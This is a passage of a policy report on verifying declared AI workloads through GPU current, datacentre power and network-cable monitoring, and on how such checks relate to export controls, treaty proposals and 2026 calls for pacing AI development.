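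In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested software that learned what the owner's declared work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of chips, which a large training run would cause.

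Kimpson's method depends on an accurate reference recording. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise so many alarms that they notice the mistake. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference data made the monitor completely miss one form of hidden training.

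Measuring a whole site would require far fewer sensors. During a large run, the chips compute in step and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same pace. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs using only two power readings a second. Over a full day, it still caught 87% of runs that used the best disguise they tried. In small-scale training, that disguise required roughly two to four times the computing to reach the same result.

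These figures come from simulated power data, not from a working data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector. Training that does not synchronise the chips would be harder to recognise, and companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the data cables instead. Devices on every cable into or out of a data centre would compute hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. This is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of a secret training run. Neither side would need to trust a processor the other had made, because simple optical splitters would copy the signal. Cankaya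 and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### How ready the parts are

Ansari's ratings of April 2026 came before all these tests. The table sets them beside the later results.

| Part | Ansari's rating | Test results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Not the subject of these tests |
| Recognising training on a chip | Deployable if the owner cooperates; near-term if not | 97% to 98% accuracy, lower for some disguised training |
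| Monitoring a site's power | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for recognising AI | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, in simulation |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | None |
| Proof of training, as in Shavit's scheme | Requires research and development | None |
| FlexHEG | Requires research and development | None |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The tests support the middle of the table but don't change that finding. They show that an outsider can often tell that a chip is training, but not how large the model is, what data it uses or whether the run has passed 10²⁶ operations. An inspector could still use the tests to decide which clusters need a closer look.

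*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches a more hopeful conclusion by combining six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. A cheater could probably evade the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress on many problems, including how to build tamper-proof server enclosures and how to check that network traffic matches the declared work.

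Treaty proposals already rely on people. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include checks on the chip and three rerunning the declared work.

### Why location checks drew more support

The need for new hardware explains part of the difference. A FlexHEG enclosure would require changes to chips or servers, while ping-based location verification needs only a firmware update. But current probes and site-level power meters work with existing chips. The 2026 tests of these methods came too late, after BIS had put ping times into the Diffusion Rule and the sponsors of the Chip Security Act had narrowed the bill's study of workload checks.

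Long development times are a stronger reason. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that hardware security would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The latest public text of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce one year to write its rule, so a sponsor who wanted results soon had good reason to choose something other than workload verification. The long timeline does not explain why Congress also lost interest in studying workload verification, since a technology that could take eight years to introduce needs early research more than one that takes a year.

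Under Shavit's scheme, companies would bring their data and model weights into a shared facility, which makes secrecy a serious obstacle. Secrecy seems to be less of a problem for a power meter, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and weights. A company could reasonably worry that a fast current probe on every server might make the same attack possible. Two readings a second from the whole building would reveal much less, so companies may find the simplest sensor the easiest to accept.

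An agreement would also need the consent of the state being inspected. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes a simple model of when such consent might last. In that model, states would have to believe that uncoordinated AI development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cheating would have to be detected early enough that the cheater had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, and states could not value winning far more than a stable balance of power. Location checks don't need this consent, because the United States can impose them as a condition of sale.

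But BIS could impose workload checks in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* even suggests checking how buyers use exported chips instead of banning sales to whole countries, which could let American companies sell more. The need for consent therefore explains why governments showed little interest in treaty verification, but not why workload checks weren't adopted in export policy either. The likelier reason there, as with the Diffusion Rule's training limits, is that BIS had no usable product to require.

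### The calls for pacing in 2026

In 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing AI development. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Later in September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI with China.

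A slower pace would require workload verification if rival companies or states had to prove that they were keeping to it. Anthropic committed only to the part about evaluators, who could ask staff about undisclosed training runs and look at internal records without a meter on any chip. These checks would be much like the interviews and whistleblower programmes in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Coordination between companies would be more demanding, because each would want to know whether the others had slowed down.

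The US–China announcement is weaker evidence of demand for workload verification, because two governments can warn each other about an accident without counting the operations anyone's chips perform. The dialogue gives negotiators somewhere to propose a limit on computing, which the 2024 Geneva talks did not lead to, but it does not itself set one. A government budget for sensors, or a trial in a working data centre, would be stronger evidence.

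ARIA, a research agency of the British government, had already funded some of the groundwork by commissioning the three FlexHEG reports of April 2025. The calls for pacing also cannot have caused the revival of technical work, because Rahman and Tajdari's tests and the design by Cankaya and colleagues came out in June 2026, before the letter. As with export controls, researchers had started work before the political event that seemed to prompt it.

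### What cloud companies could check

Export enforcers have their own reason to check more than where chips are, because chips can be used remotely. The November 2026 rule makes a data centre's licence depend on who rents its chips. Rahman and Tajdari had already argued that registering and locating chips is not enough if the regulator does not know what the chips are doing.

Cloud companies are also in a better position to check workloads than treaty inspectors. They control the machines, so a customer cannot easily falsify the chip's readings. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could alert a cloud company when a customer who claims to be running a website is training a model. It could also help detect customers who split one training run between several providers to stay below a threshold, although the providers would have to share what they found.

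For the most part, though, the rule requires checks on customers' identity rather than their work. A Chinese-owned company above the threshold needs a licence whether it trains a model or only runs one. The main exception is the exemption for recommender systems, where the 2026 classifiers would be of limited use. They can recognise training, but companies train recommender systems too, so someone would have to develop and test a different classifier to distinguish those systems from other models.

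Remote access therefore pushes enforcement towards checking customers first and workloads only in special cases. Ansari classes identity checks by cloud companies as a near-term measure and says the main difficulty is coordination between providers, since a customer refused by one can go to another. These checks could also help verify an agreement, because an inspector who finds a suspicious training run needs to know whose it is.

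### Groundwork for an agreement, or an obstacle?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* outlines how export controls could lead to an agreement. Companies would first improve chip security to protect their models and meet export rules. Governments would then require the same features in foreign data centres, and years of use would expose their flaws. If a serious AI incident later persuaded the major powers to cooperate, they could extend the existing system as a stopgap while they designed a better one together.

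The sketch relied on the Diffusion Rule, which set security conditions for foreign data centres that held the most advanced models. The location checks that outlasted that rule require much less of a chip than FlexHEG does. They would give companies practice in issuing keys, updating firmware and following up on chips that do not reply, but they would not produce a meter, a guarantee processor or a way to verify a training record.

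Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, also collects data on power use, one of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on. Nvidia could perhaps add a rough workload check without new hardware. Such a check would help a regulator, but it would also give foreign customers a new reason to distrust software they had installed to find faulty chips.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that rival states may reject existing commercial designs because companies rush products to market and because a designer can hide a subtle weakness. They mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. China would have even more reason to distrust a chip feature that Washington had used for years to keep technology from it. It might also respond by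 buying fewer American chips and making more of its own, which would leave inspectors with hardware that lacked these features.

No public evidence shows that location checks have made China less willing to discuss an agreement. At Geneva, Chinese officials objected to the export restrictions themselves, which would remain even without location checks. The checks might add to the resentment, or they might reduce it if they allowed the United States to loosen its rules for other countries, as CNAS and IAPS hoped. Looser rules for other countries would do little for China, which the checks would still be meant to exclude.

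Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to build a system without such trust. Engineers from both sides could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs didn't match. Each bloc could also make one of two nested enclosures. They think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which would be affordable if the agreement mattered enough.

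Power meters and cable taps would depend even less on technology developed for export controls. Inspectors could bring their own sensors and attach them to both American and Huawei chips, without relying on a key from Nvidia. If an agreement used mainly such devices, the location checks of the 2020s would have contributed little technology to it, and China would have less reason to object to the devices' origin. The two governments would still have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.
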